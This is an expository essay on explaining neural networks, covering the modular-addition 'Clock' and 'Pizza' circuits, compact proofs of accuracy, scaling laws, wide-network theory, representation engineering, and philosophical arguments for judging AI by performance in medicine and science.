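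Finally, the network gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. For an answer *c*, which has the angle *z* = 2π*kc*/113, the score from one frequency is

cos(*x* + *y* − *z*) = cos(*x* + *y*) cos *z* + sin(*x* + *y*) sin *z*

The values of cos *z* and sin *z* are the same for every sum, so they can simply be weights. The network adds up the scores from its different frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we ignore the fact that it gives some of them more weight than others, the total for *c* is

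*S*(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52

When *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113. Every angle is then a whole number of turns, every cosine is 1, and the total is 5. No other answer can reach 5, because a cosine equals 1 only at a whole number of turns and, since 113 is prime, *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) is a multiple of 113 only if *a* + *b* − *c* is. The table gives the scores of four possible answers to 50 + 80.

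| Answer *c* | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The row for 25 shows why the network needs several frequencies. At frequency 14, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so 25 gets nearly the same score as the right answer, 17, and a little noise could make the network choose 25 instead. But frequency 35 puts 25 on almost the opposite side of the circle from 17. Over all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which both get about 2.59, far below the score for 17.

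Nobody designed this method into the network. It can be written out in about a page, while the network has 200,000 weights, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from size fails for this network at least.

### How the interventions came out

To test whether they had imposed this neat description on the weights, Nanda and colleagues replaced or deleted parts of the computation and measured the loss, which falls as the network becomes more confident in the right answers. The intact network had a loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably. Deleting any of the other frequencies did no harm, and deleting everything outside the five reduced the loss by 70%.

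They also examined which patterns in the ReLU units' activations the output weights use. The account implies that only ten patterns matter, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers kept those ten and discarded everything else, the loss halved. When they discarded the ten and kept the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

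These results are strong because a made-up explanation would have been very unlikely to predict which few patterns the network needed. The improvement after the deletions suggests that much of the rest was noise. But the fit was imperfect. The five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores, and 79 of the 512 units did not closely match a simple formula in a single frequency.

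The explanation also showed that the network had learned its method gradually, which could not be seen from its answers alone. Early in training, the network got its training examples right and most other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other sums rose suddenly, an effect that researchers call grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the method had been forming since about pass 1,400. The jump came when weight decay, a part of the training rule that shrinks weights, removed what the network had memorised.

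### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks always learn this method, which they named the Clock. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed at a constant value so that it could not respond to the input. They concluded that the networks with constant attention had learned a different method, which they named the Pizza.

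The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles, as the Clock method does. On a clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 3 from the centre. The numbers 8 and 10 add up to 18, which is also 6 on the dial, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three midpoints are on one line through the centre. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, or in other words which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

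The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. In the formula for the scores, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

Clock: cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59)
Pizza: |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/59)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/59)

The factor is close to zero when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle for frequency *k*. Using several frequencies also helps here, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one network with constant attention, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of sums, and three circles together gave it for 91.4%.

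Zhong and colleagues had good evidence that the two kinds of network differed. The Pizza method uses only the midpoint of the inputs, so a small change to either input should affect the scores in the same way. This symmetry measured 99% in a typical network with constant attention and 33% in a typical ordinary one. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. When the researchers gradually increased the strength of attention across training runs, the networks switched rather sharply from Pizza to Clock.

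If a small change in design produces a different algorithm, universality is doubtful even for addition. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two algorithms are versions of one more abstract method. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of nearly evenly spaced numbers, as frequency 14 does in the table when it fails to separate 17 from 25. The network then finds the one number that is in every frequency's set. This is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions.

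In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues went further and argued that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They took two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one Clock and one Pizza, and grouped the ReLU units by frequency. In both networks, the sums entering those units, before the ReLU was applied, formed a flat disc, the shape that the Pizza method predicts. The units in the supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which was meant to be the mark of a Pizza. The team found the same patterns in hundreds of newly trained networks.

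They also proved a theorem that explains it. Suppose each unit receives a wave that depends on *a* plus a wave of the same frequency that depends on *b*. If the two waves are shifted by equal amounts, the result is a disc. If the shifts are independent, the result is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc. The other networks added or mixed the two inputs first, but networks that received them side by side did learn the torus.

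The evidence for a shared shape is convincing because it comes from the networks that had seemed to differ. Whether the networks run the same algorithm depends on how much detail one includes. The activations of the two published networks form similar shapes, but the networks still differ greatly in the symmetry that Zhong and colleagues measured. Many other networks fall outside the dispute. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. Their standard for a clean circle was strict, so some of the networks that didn't meet it may have been nearly circular. They left those networks for later study.

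Much of the original explanation is not in dispute. Both methods use the circles, the small set of frequencies and the final sum of cosines, which are the parts that Nanda and colleagues tested most directly with their interventions. The doubtful part is the middle step, where the network is supposed to multiply sines and cosines.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that nobody had explained that step. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the ReLU layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that in Pizza networks the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/59, the integral is

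∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

with φ running over a full turn. A student estimates such an area by drawing many thin rectangles under the curve and adding them up. Each ReLU unit supplies one rectangle. It has its own value of φ, and the angle in its output weights is almost exactly double the angle in its input weights, as the formula requires. The result holds for 150 other networks that they trained. It is a satisfying answer, and few people would have guessed it from the successful description of the layer's inputs and outputs.

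### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Researchers can disagree for years about a network that adds two numbers, so a test of explanations that doesn't rely on anyone's impression would help. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes one. An explanation should make it easier to prove that the network is accurate, so the test judges an explanation by how short a proof it allows and how high an accuracy the proof guarantees.

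A good explanation of a network should allow a proof that guarantees high accuracy and is much shorter than checking every possible input. Checking every input gives the network's exact accuracy, but it takes enormous effort and requires no understanding of how the network works. At the other extreme, a proof that the network is right at least 0% of the time is trivial but useless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes judging explanations by the proofs they allow as a way of scoring accuracy and simplicity together. A false explanation leads to a weak guarantee rather than an inflated one, because the proof has to hold whether or not the explanation is true.

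Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 17 million possible inputs. They trained 151 of these networks, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. So if the input is 60 and three copies of 59, the 60 should get a little over half of the attention, and one would expect mistakes on inputs like this.

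The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the pattern, with results averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the main paths through the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
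| Use the whole explanation, with a cruder estimate of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy clearly succeeds. It needs about four million times less arithmetic than the full count, and its result is less than five percentage points lower. It works because the researchers proved that if a network is right on certain simple inputs, each containing no more than three different numbers, it must also be right on many mixtures of those inputs.

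The shorter proofs guarantee much less, although the networks are just as accurate as before. Part of the reason is that the explanation is only approximately true. Where the networks matched it more closely, the guarantees were better for proofs of the same length. But the proofs in the last two rows of the table use the same explanation and differ in how cleverly they add up its errors. A low guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that nobody has found the best proof, and the test does not show which.

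Small unexplained remainders cause the most trouble. In these networks, a single pattern determines almost all of the attention, and it is about 620 times stronger than the next one. That pattern comes from multiplying several matrices together, each of which contains a little structureless noise as well as the part researchers understand. A proof has to allow for the worst way the noise could combine. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They will usually add up to around 100, but a proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for 10,000. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

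They suspect that there is often no short reason why the noise in a network doesn't build up. If so, the problem will get worse in networks with many layers. One solution would be to replace strict proof with the Alignment Research Center's heuristic explanations, which would give more realistic numbers. But such an estimate offers no protection if the remainder contains a rare, harmful behaviour that only looks like noise.

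The method has helped to settle one disagreement. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis of modular addition to other groups, which are mathematical systems with an operation that resembles addition. Other researchers then studied the same networks and described a different algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both sides had overlooked and combined the two accounts. For networks that work with the rearrangements of five objects, neither earlier explanation gave a useful guarantee. The combined one guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to check every input. This is real progress, but most of the networks still lack a guarantee that strong, and the saving in time is small.

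### From sums to larger networks

The addition network shows that training can produce an orderly mechanism rather than a tangle. Ordinary training, helped by weight decay, found a compact method for modular addition, whereas Wolfram's random search usually missed the simple solution to his 50-step problem. The explanation of the network also gives a standard for what explanations can achieve, since it predicts the scores of sums nobody has looked at and the effects of deletions nobody has tried.

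Still, larger networks lack several things that made this work possible. Nanda and colleagues knew what the network was computing before they started, and mathematicians had worked out the relevant identities centuries earlier. A researcher who sees sines and cosines in a network that does modular addition has a good idea of what to look for. Even a small change of task can remove this advantage. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some operations in modular arithmetic have no known algorithm of this kind, which makes them harder to analyse exactly. Nobody has a formula for summarising a contract, so a researcher who found the circuits responsible might not recognise them.

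Researchers could also check the addition network on all 12,769 sums. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, so an explanation that passes every test may still fail on inputs that nobody tried. Compact proofs are meant to remove the need to check every input, but there is no theorem to prove without an exact definition of a right answer. Such a definition exists for finding the largest of four numbers, but not for giving a helpful or honest reply.

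The addition network also does only one thing. Nanda and colleagues say that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work. Several teams have since spent years on the same problem and still disagree about the middle step. At that rate, people could never explain a model with millions of circuits one at a time. They would need programs that do most of the analysis, or circuits similar enough that one explanation covers many of them.

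Gao thinks rigorous work on small models will reveal motifs that recur in larger ones. He proposes moving to larger models in stages, starting with a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018. This would test the programme much better than another network that does arithmetic, because nobody knows in advance what algorithms a language model contains.

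## The case for explaining training and large-scale patterns instead

Developers know exactly how they trained a language model, even if they don't know what algorithms it learned. Some researchers therefore look for explanations in the training procedure or in patterns across the whole network, and are content to leave most individual weights unexplained.

### A short program and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a program which defines a network and trains it to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand every line. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

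They explain the difference in terms of compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording think any such list would leave out rules that matter a great deal. Photograph recognition also seems hard to compress. Researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of images, could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to read.

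On their account, the complexity comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a person or a network has to learn them from experience. People can understand how the network learns them in terms of its architecture, its objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and its learning rule.

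Lillicrap and Kording judge understanding by what it lets people do. Someone who understands the training program can adapt it to new tasks, whereas someone who has only the weights can do little beyond the original task. They think real understanding of a trained network would let engineers write an equally good one without training it.

That is a very demanding standard. A mechanic can explain why an engine stalled without being able to design one. The training program also doesn't explain a network's individual moves, as the earlier Go example showed. Some trained networks do have short descriptions, as the addition network shows. This is consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's view because addition is a simple domain, and they allow that someone may eventually understand an ImageNet network too. Their argument for starting with training is good, but it is weaker as a reason to stop studying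 the weights.

### A mechanics of learning

A person can read a training program and still not know what it will produce. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that researchers are beginning to close this gap. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because everything about training can be measured. They expect a theory that resembles a branch of physics, and they call it *learning mechanics*. It would predict coarse quantities, such as a network's final error, and leave out most of the detail. It would aim to be right on average, without guarantees about the worst case.

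Simon and colleagues base this forecast on five kinds of result: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple laws found by experiment, theories of the settings developers choose, and similarities between networks trained in different ways.

A network without the bend at zero is an example of the first kind. It can compute only weighted sums, but its training is still complicated because the weights in successive layers multiply one another. In the smallest case there are two weights in a row, and training has to bring their product *u* to a target *s*, the strength of some pattern in the data. If the weights start out equal and the steps are very small, then

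rate of change of *u* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

The product grows slowly while it is near zero, then quickly, and levels off at *s*. If it starts at 0.001, then by time 2 a pattern of strength 4 has almost reached its full value, while a pattern of strength 1 has reached about 5% of its own. The network therefore learns the patterns one after another, strongest first. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed this in 2014 for deeper networks of this type, under particular starting conditions. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions first. This analysis explains the order in which the network learned, which the finished weights don't reveal.

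A law found by experiment links the step size, which sets how far each weight moves, to how sharply the error curves. Suppose the error for a weight *w* is ½λ*w*², where λ measures the curvature. One training step multiplies *w* by (1 − step size × λ). With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 19, the weight becomes −0.9*w*, which overshoots zero but ends up closer to it. With λ = 21, it becomes −1.1*w*, and the error grows at every step. The boundary is 2 divided by the step size, or 20 here. When researchers trained three kinds of network on small images, using all the data at every step, the sharpest curvature rose to this boundary and then stayed near it. Theorists can largely explain why it stays there, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

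Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they think each can help the other. A theory of training could establish when features correspond to directions in the activations, when a circuit occupies only a few components, and why circuits form. In return, interpretability discoveries such as the waves in the addition network give theorists specific results to derive.

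They concede that learning mechanics would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models. They list formally defining a "feature", a term much of the field already relies on, among the problems for the next decade. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests, and it is strongest for a few quantities that researchers can average over many weights or examples.

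### Scaling laws

The most useful of these quantities is a model's *loss*. A language model gives a probability *p* to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the average of −ln *p* for the tokens that actually follow. Within one family of designs, the final loss depends in a regular way on the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

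*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *AC*^(−α)

Here *C* is the computation used in training, though it can also stand for model size or the amount of data. *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large *C* gets, and researchers find *A* and α by fitting the formula to experimental results.

Suppose a developer makes three small training runs and wants to know how a much larger one will turn out.

| Computation | Loss | Loss above the floor |
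|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.25 (predicted) | 0.25 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 1.0 and the second by 0.5. This fits a floor of 2, with the excess above it halving each time. The exponent α is then ln 2/ln 100, or about 0.15, and the law is *L*(*C*) = 2 + 2*C*^(−0.15). We can calculate the fourth row from this law without training the large model.

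According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made such a prediction shortly after GPT-4's main training run began. It fitted the law to models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation and accurately predicted the final loss on its own internal code. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one model in a publicly released series, reports a more open test. The developers registered their forecast in advance, so they could not adjust the law after seeing the result. The forecast used 300 times less computation than the largest run and came within 0.2% of its final loss.

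Loss falls slowly as models grow and use more computation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, when data is plentiful. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys studies that relate loss to computation and assume no lower limit on the loss, and finds that nearly all give an exponent of about 0.05. At that rate, halving the loss would take about a million times (2²⁰) as much computation.

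The laws also have limits. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers usually hold the architecture and training data fixed when studying them, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the laws as local descriptions, because the slope can change from one range to another. A law that sets no minimum loss must eventually fail, because it predicts that loss will approach zero, and no model can predict ordinary text perfectly.

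Scaling laws predict a model's loss but don't explain why the loss follows them. Simon and colleagues compare them to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found by observation and explained later. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer part of the explanation for models limited by their supply of data. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context gets longer. The two are plausibly connected because more text reveals fainter correlations, between tokens farther apart, and so lets a model use more context. They derive the scaling law's exponent from these two measurements alone, with no constants to adjust, and it closely matches experiments on two quite different collections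 of text. If the result holds more widely, the structure of language will explain how quickly language models improve with data, without anyone having to interpret the models' weights.

### Very wide networks

Physicists derive the ideal gas law by letting the number of molecules go to infinity, and the result is accurate for an ordinary tank of gas. Deep learning theorists do something similar with a layer's width, the number of units it contains. In a wide enough layer, no single unit has much effect, so they can describe how the units are distributed without tracking each one.

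How such a network learns depends on how it combines its units. Let the output be

*f* = (*a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *aₙhₙ*)/*nᶜ*

where the *h*'s are activations and the *a*'s are weights, all of size about 1, and *c* is a number the designer chooses. Before training, the products have random signs and mostly cancel. Training pushes them all in a helpful direction, so their changes add up. If each product changes by δ, the output changes by *n*δ/*nᶜ*. To change the output by 1 in a network with 10,000 units, each product has to change by only 0.01 if *c* = ½, but by 1 if *c* = 1.

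Theorists call the first case *lazy*. The units hardly change, so they keep detecting whatever their random starting weights made them detect. The mathematics is then very simple: with small steps and squared error, the trained network compares a new input with each training example, using a fixed measure of similarity, and takes a weighted sum of the results. But practical networks usually have to learn new features, which happens only in the second case, called *rich*. The limit theorists can solve most completely is therefore the less realistic one, although they have used it to develop methods for tracing an output to particular training examples.

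The rich case has led to a practical rule for choosing the step size. A small calculation shows why width matters. Suppose the output is simply *a*₁*h*₁ + … + *aₙhₙ*, every *h* equals 1, and the output is too low by an amount *e*. With half the squared difference as the error, one training step raises each *a* by step size × *e*, and so raises the output by *n* × step size × *e*. With 100 units and a step size of 0.005, one step removes half the error. With 1,000 units, the same step size moves the output by five times the error, and training goes out of control. Dividing the step size by ten solves the problem. So the developer can write

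step size = η₀/*n*

and look for the best η₀ on a small network.

Greg Yang and colleagues worked out rules of this kind for every layer, covering the starting weights as well as the step size, so that the units keep learning features at any width. Simon and colleagues show the effect with transformers of several widths trained on Wikipedia text. The best step size fell as the networks got wider under the usual rules, but stayed nearly constant under the new ones. A developer could therefore find it on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and use it for a wide one. The theory applies only in the limit of infinite width, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

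Nguyen counts wide-network theory and scaling laws among the few theories of deep learning that apply far beyond the experiments they were based on. He still ranks them well below theories such as gravitation, which applies both on the ground and to the Moon. In particular, no theory reliably identifies in advance which inputs are too unlike the training data for a network to handle. A hospital that relied on a network to read scans would need to know which scans it couldn't handle.

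### Finding a direction and using it

Large-scale patterns also exist inside trained networks. In their essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should start with these patterns rather than with circuits, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule. They recommend *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for meaning in the activity of many units at once.

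A simple version begins with contrasting examples. To find how a model represents honesty, a researcher might tell it to answer a set of questions truthfully and then tell it to lie in answer to the same questions. She records the activations at one layer, averages them for each group and subtracts one average from the other. Since a list of activations gives the position of a point in a space with one dimension per unit, the difference is a direction in that space. With three units instead of thousands, the numbers might be:

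Truthful average: (2, 5, 1)
Lying average: (0, 5, 2)
Direction: (2, 0, −1)

The second unit is the most active, but it plays no part in the direction because it is equally active in both groups. To score a new answer, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products. The truthful average scores 3 and the lying average scores −2. An answer with activations of (1.8, 7, 1.1) scores 2.5, so it resembles the truthful ones. To change the model's behaviour, she adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and the later layers use the changed activations. Adding the direction once to the lying average gives the truthful average.

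Hendrycks and Hiscott report that they have used representation engineering to make models more honest and more robust against attacks, and to remove dangerous knowledge. They are describing their own work and give no measurements, so their essay is better evidence of the method's range than of its reliability. One commenter objected that a concept might correspond to a steady direction only in some contexts, and that the method could fail when a request is ambiguous or the model faces conflicting demands.

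In an online comment, another reader described a study of a small language model trained further on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Removing 13 of 15 individual features made almost no difference to the model's predictions, but three groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature. The comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that the two approaches may overlap, because the study found these groups with sparse autoencoders, a tool that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise.

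### From averages to single answers

A scaling law does not explain why a network labelled a patient's scan as a tumour, since two networks with the same average error can disagree about that scan. Averages can also mislead people who care only about performance. A model with a loss of 1 on one kind of text and 3 on another has the same average as a model with a loss of 2 on both. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 transformers to track how such differences between kinds of text change with scale, because the average conceals them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the criticism to individual tokens, whose separate losses predicted performance on practical tasks better than the average loss did. Krajewski et al. (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy on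 such tasks directly, for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those they had tried. Accuracy is closer to what users want to know, but it is still a percentage calculated over many questions.

A direction comes closer to explaining a single answer, since a researcher can measure it for that answer. But controlling a model with a direction is different from knowing how the model works. Doctors relieved pain with aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists discovered its mechanism. If adding the honesty direction makes a model more truthful, the later layers respond to that direction, but the experiment doesn't show what they do with it or whether "honesty" is the right name. If the model's lies were also longer than its truthful answers, the direction might partly represent length. The researcher could check by comparing short lies with long truthful answers, but she would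 first have to think of length as a possible explanation.

Defenders of large-scale explanation can reply that scientists explain gases and weather this way. The pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day because the air inside gets warmer, whatever the individual molecules do. Lillicrap and Kording reject this comparison for the brain. They argue that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and bear traces of the animal's whole life. A trained unit is more like the brain cell, because its weights depend on the whole course of training. Wide-network theory weakens the objection by showing that a layer's distribution can be enough to predict how the network learns. In the rich case, however, groups of units specialise, and the distribution becomes much more complicated than a gas's.

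Weather is a better comparison for explaining a single answer than the gas law, which does not explain the path of one molecule, though hardly anyone asks about that. Meteorologists can explain why a particular storm hit a particular town, because temperature, pressure and moisture summarise the air well enough to account for what it did next. A few directions could explain a network's answer in the same way if they summarised its activations equally well. Researchers can test this as they test circuits, by scrambling everything outside those directions and checking whether the answer stays the same. Successful steering is much weaker evidence, because it leaves the rest of the activations in place.

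## The case for relying on performance without explanation

Researchers who look for circuits, scaling laws or directions assume that an explanation of a trained network is worth having. Some philosophers ask what purpose the explanation would serve. A patient wants a tumour detector to find tumours, and if careful trials show that it finds more than her doctor does, an account of its weights may add nothing she needs. This is instrumentalism about what people should demand of a system, and whether it is right does not depend on why developers put performance first in practice.

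### Medicine before mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London defended this view in 2019 with examples from medicine. He argues that doctors often don't know nearly all the causes that matter, as a structural engineer does when explaining from the strength of the materials and the expected load why a bridge will stand. Critics of opaque systems often expect medical experts to give the same kind of explanation. But psychiatrists have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century on the basis of its results, without being certain why it works.

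Medical theories have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from a breast with cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The organisers stopped it early because those people were getting cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. Doctors who trusted the theory behind the supplements over the trial would have harmed their patients.

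London therefore wants regulators to treat a network much like a drug. They would approve it for a specific use after tests on varied data and a trial against the current standard of care, and hospitals would keep checking its accuracy. He considers a general preference for simple, readable models dangerous. If a network finds 950 of every 1,000 cancers and a readable model finds 920, a hospital that insists on the readable model misses 30 more cancers and needs to show a benefit that makes up for them.

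London's argument is a good one against requiring an explanation before every use. It gives less reason to think that explanations of networks are worthless, because London's examples concern mistaken theories about the body. The claim that a network relied on a mark in the corner of a scan is about the network, and an engineer can test it by covering the corner.

London discusses a well-known case in which relying on trials alone would be risky. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues described a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate but readable model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London objects that the network was right about who dies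 under the usual care, which is what it was built to predict. The mistake would be to use it to answer a different question, such as who can safely go without that care.

He is correct about that, but a hospital that judged the network by results alone would have trouble discovering the mistake. The network would do well on past records, however many were tested, because the deaths in them already reflect the intensive care. To expose the danger, the hospital would have to use the scores to assign beds and then count the deaths. Someone who could see that asthma lowered the score could foresee the problem without putting a patient at risk.

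### What the demand for explanation is for

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. They overlook other solutions, she says, when they treat a lack of interpretability as the problem. For example, a lender worried about discrimination can compare how its network treats different groups. If the network would have approved 90% of the men and 70% of the women among past borrowers who repaid their loans, the lender has evidence of unfair treatment without examining the network's weights. It can also measure whether retraining closes the gap.

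Such a test works if someone has thought of the right groups to compare and has enough cases in each. It would miss a network that wrongly turned down people who had moved house twice in a year if nobody thought to check them. Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest for goals that people can state in advance and measure, and weaker for unexpected faults, the kind Amodei hopes to find with his "MRI for AI".

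Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation comes from an action and the harm it may do. He asks his daughter for a reason if she hits her brother, but she doesn't owe him one if she starts dancing. Requiring all AI to be explicable would be as odd as requiring it of all children. In his view, a fraud detector that blocks a bank card until the customer confirms a purchase only has to be accurate, and so does a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The program was right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average.

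Robbins thinks the emergency program cannot cause harm, because a cardiac arrest it misses would have gone no better without it. But he acknowledges in a footnote that operators might start relying on the program and stop noticing the signs themselves. This problem is more serious than its place in a footnote suggests, because whether a use is low-risk depends partly on how people change their habits around the system, and they often discover that only after adopting it.

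Some decisions, such as refusing someone a loan, need an explanation. Robbins argues that the explanation helps only if a person can check that the network's reasons are acceptable, which requires already knowing which reasons are acceptable. A programmer could then write those reasons into an ordinary program and do without the network. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make such decisions at all. This would exclude opaque systems from lending and criminal sentencing however well they performed, so the argument does not justify using them in general.

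The catch is also weaker than it looks, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones or decide how much each should count. A loan officer knows that debt and income matter and that an applicant's height doesn't, but she may not know how much debt is too much for someone with large savings and an irregular income. A network could learn that from past loans, and she could still reject any decision that depended on height.

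### Finding a hypothesis and justifying one

Scientists can sometimes use an opaque network without having to trust it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Eamon Duede distinguishes using a network to find a hypothesis from using it to justify one, and argues that opacity is a problem only for justification.

His main example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians can describe a knot by its geometric or algebraic properties, and they suspected that the two were connected but didn't know exactly how. A team trained a network to predict one algebraic property, called the signature, from a list of geometric ones. Its accuracy was about 78%, far better than chance, so some connection probably existed. The team then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each geometric property, and three stood out. The mathematicians used these three to guess a formula,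 found counterexamples, revised the formula and proved the revised version. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would be just as sound if the network's accuracy had been a fluke.

Duede also describes a network that predicted where an earthquake's aftershocks would occur. It scored 0.85 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. The network's success prompted geophysicists to look for what the theory lacked, and they found three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. They could judge the improved theory by their field's usual standards.

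This defence covers any output that people can check in some other way. A mathematician can check a network's proof, and a programmer can test its code. The defence does not extend to outputs that people have to act on without such a check. Duede accepts that opacity raises real doubts about a medical diagnosis, because a doctor often cannot wait to see whether the tumour grows.

Boge is less confident that discoveries made with networks will lead to understanding. In a physicist's equation for a mass bouncing on a spring, each symbol stands for something, such as friction or the frequency of the bounce. A trained network's weights have no such assigned meanings, so he calls the models that networks produce instruments that do not explain. He also distinguishes not knowing how a network learns from not knowing what it has learned about the data. The mathematicians in the knot example could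 work out what their network had learned because they had chosen the geometric properties themselves. Boge worries that a network sorting unlabelled data could pick out something for which scientists have no concept, leaving them with a discovery they could not understand.

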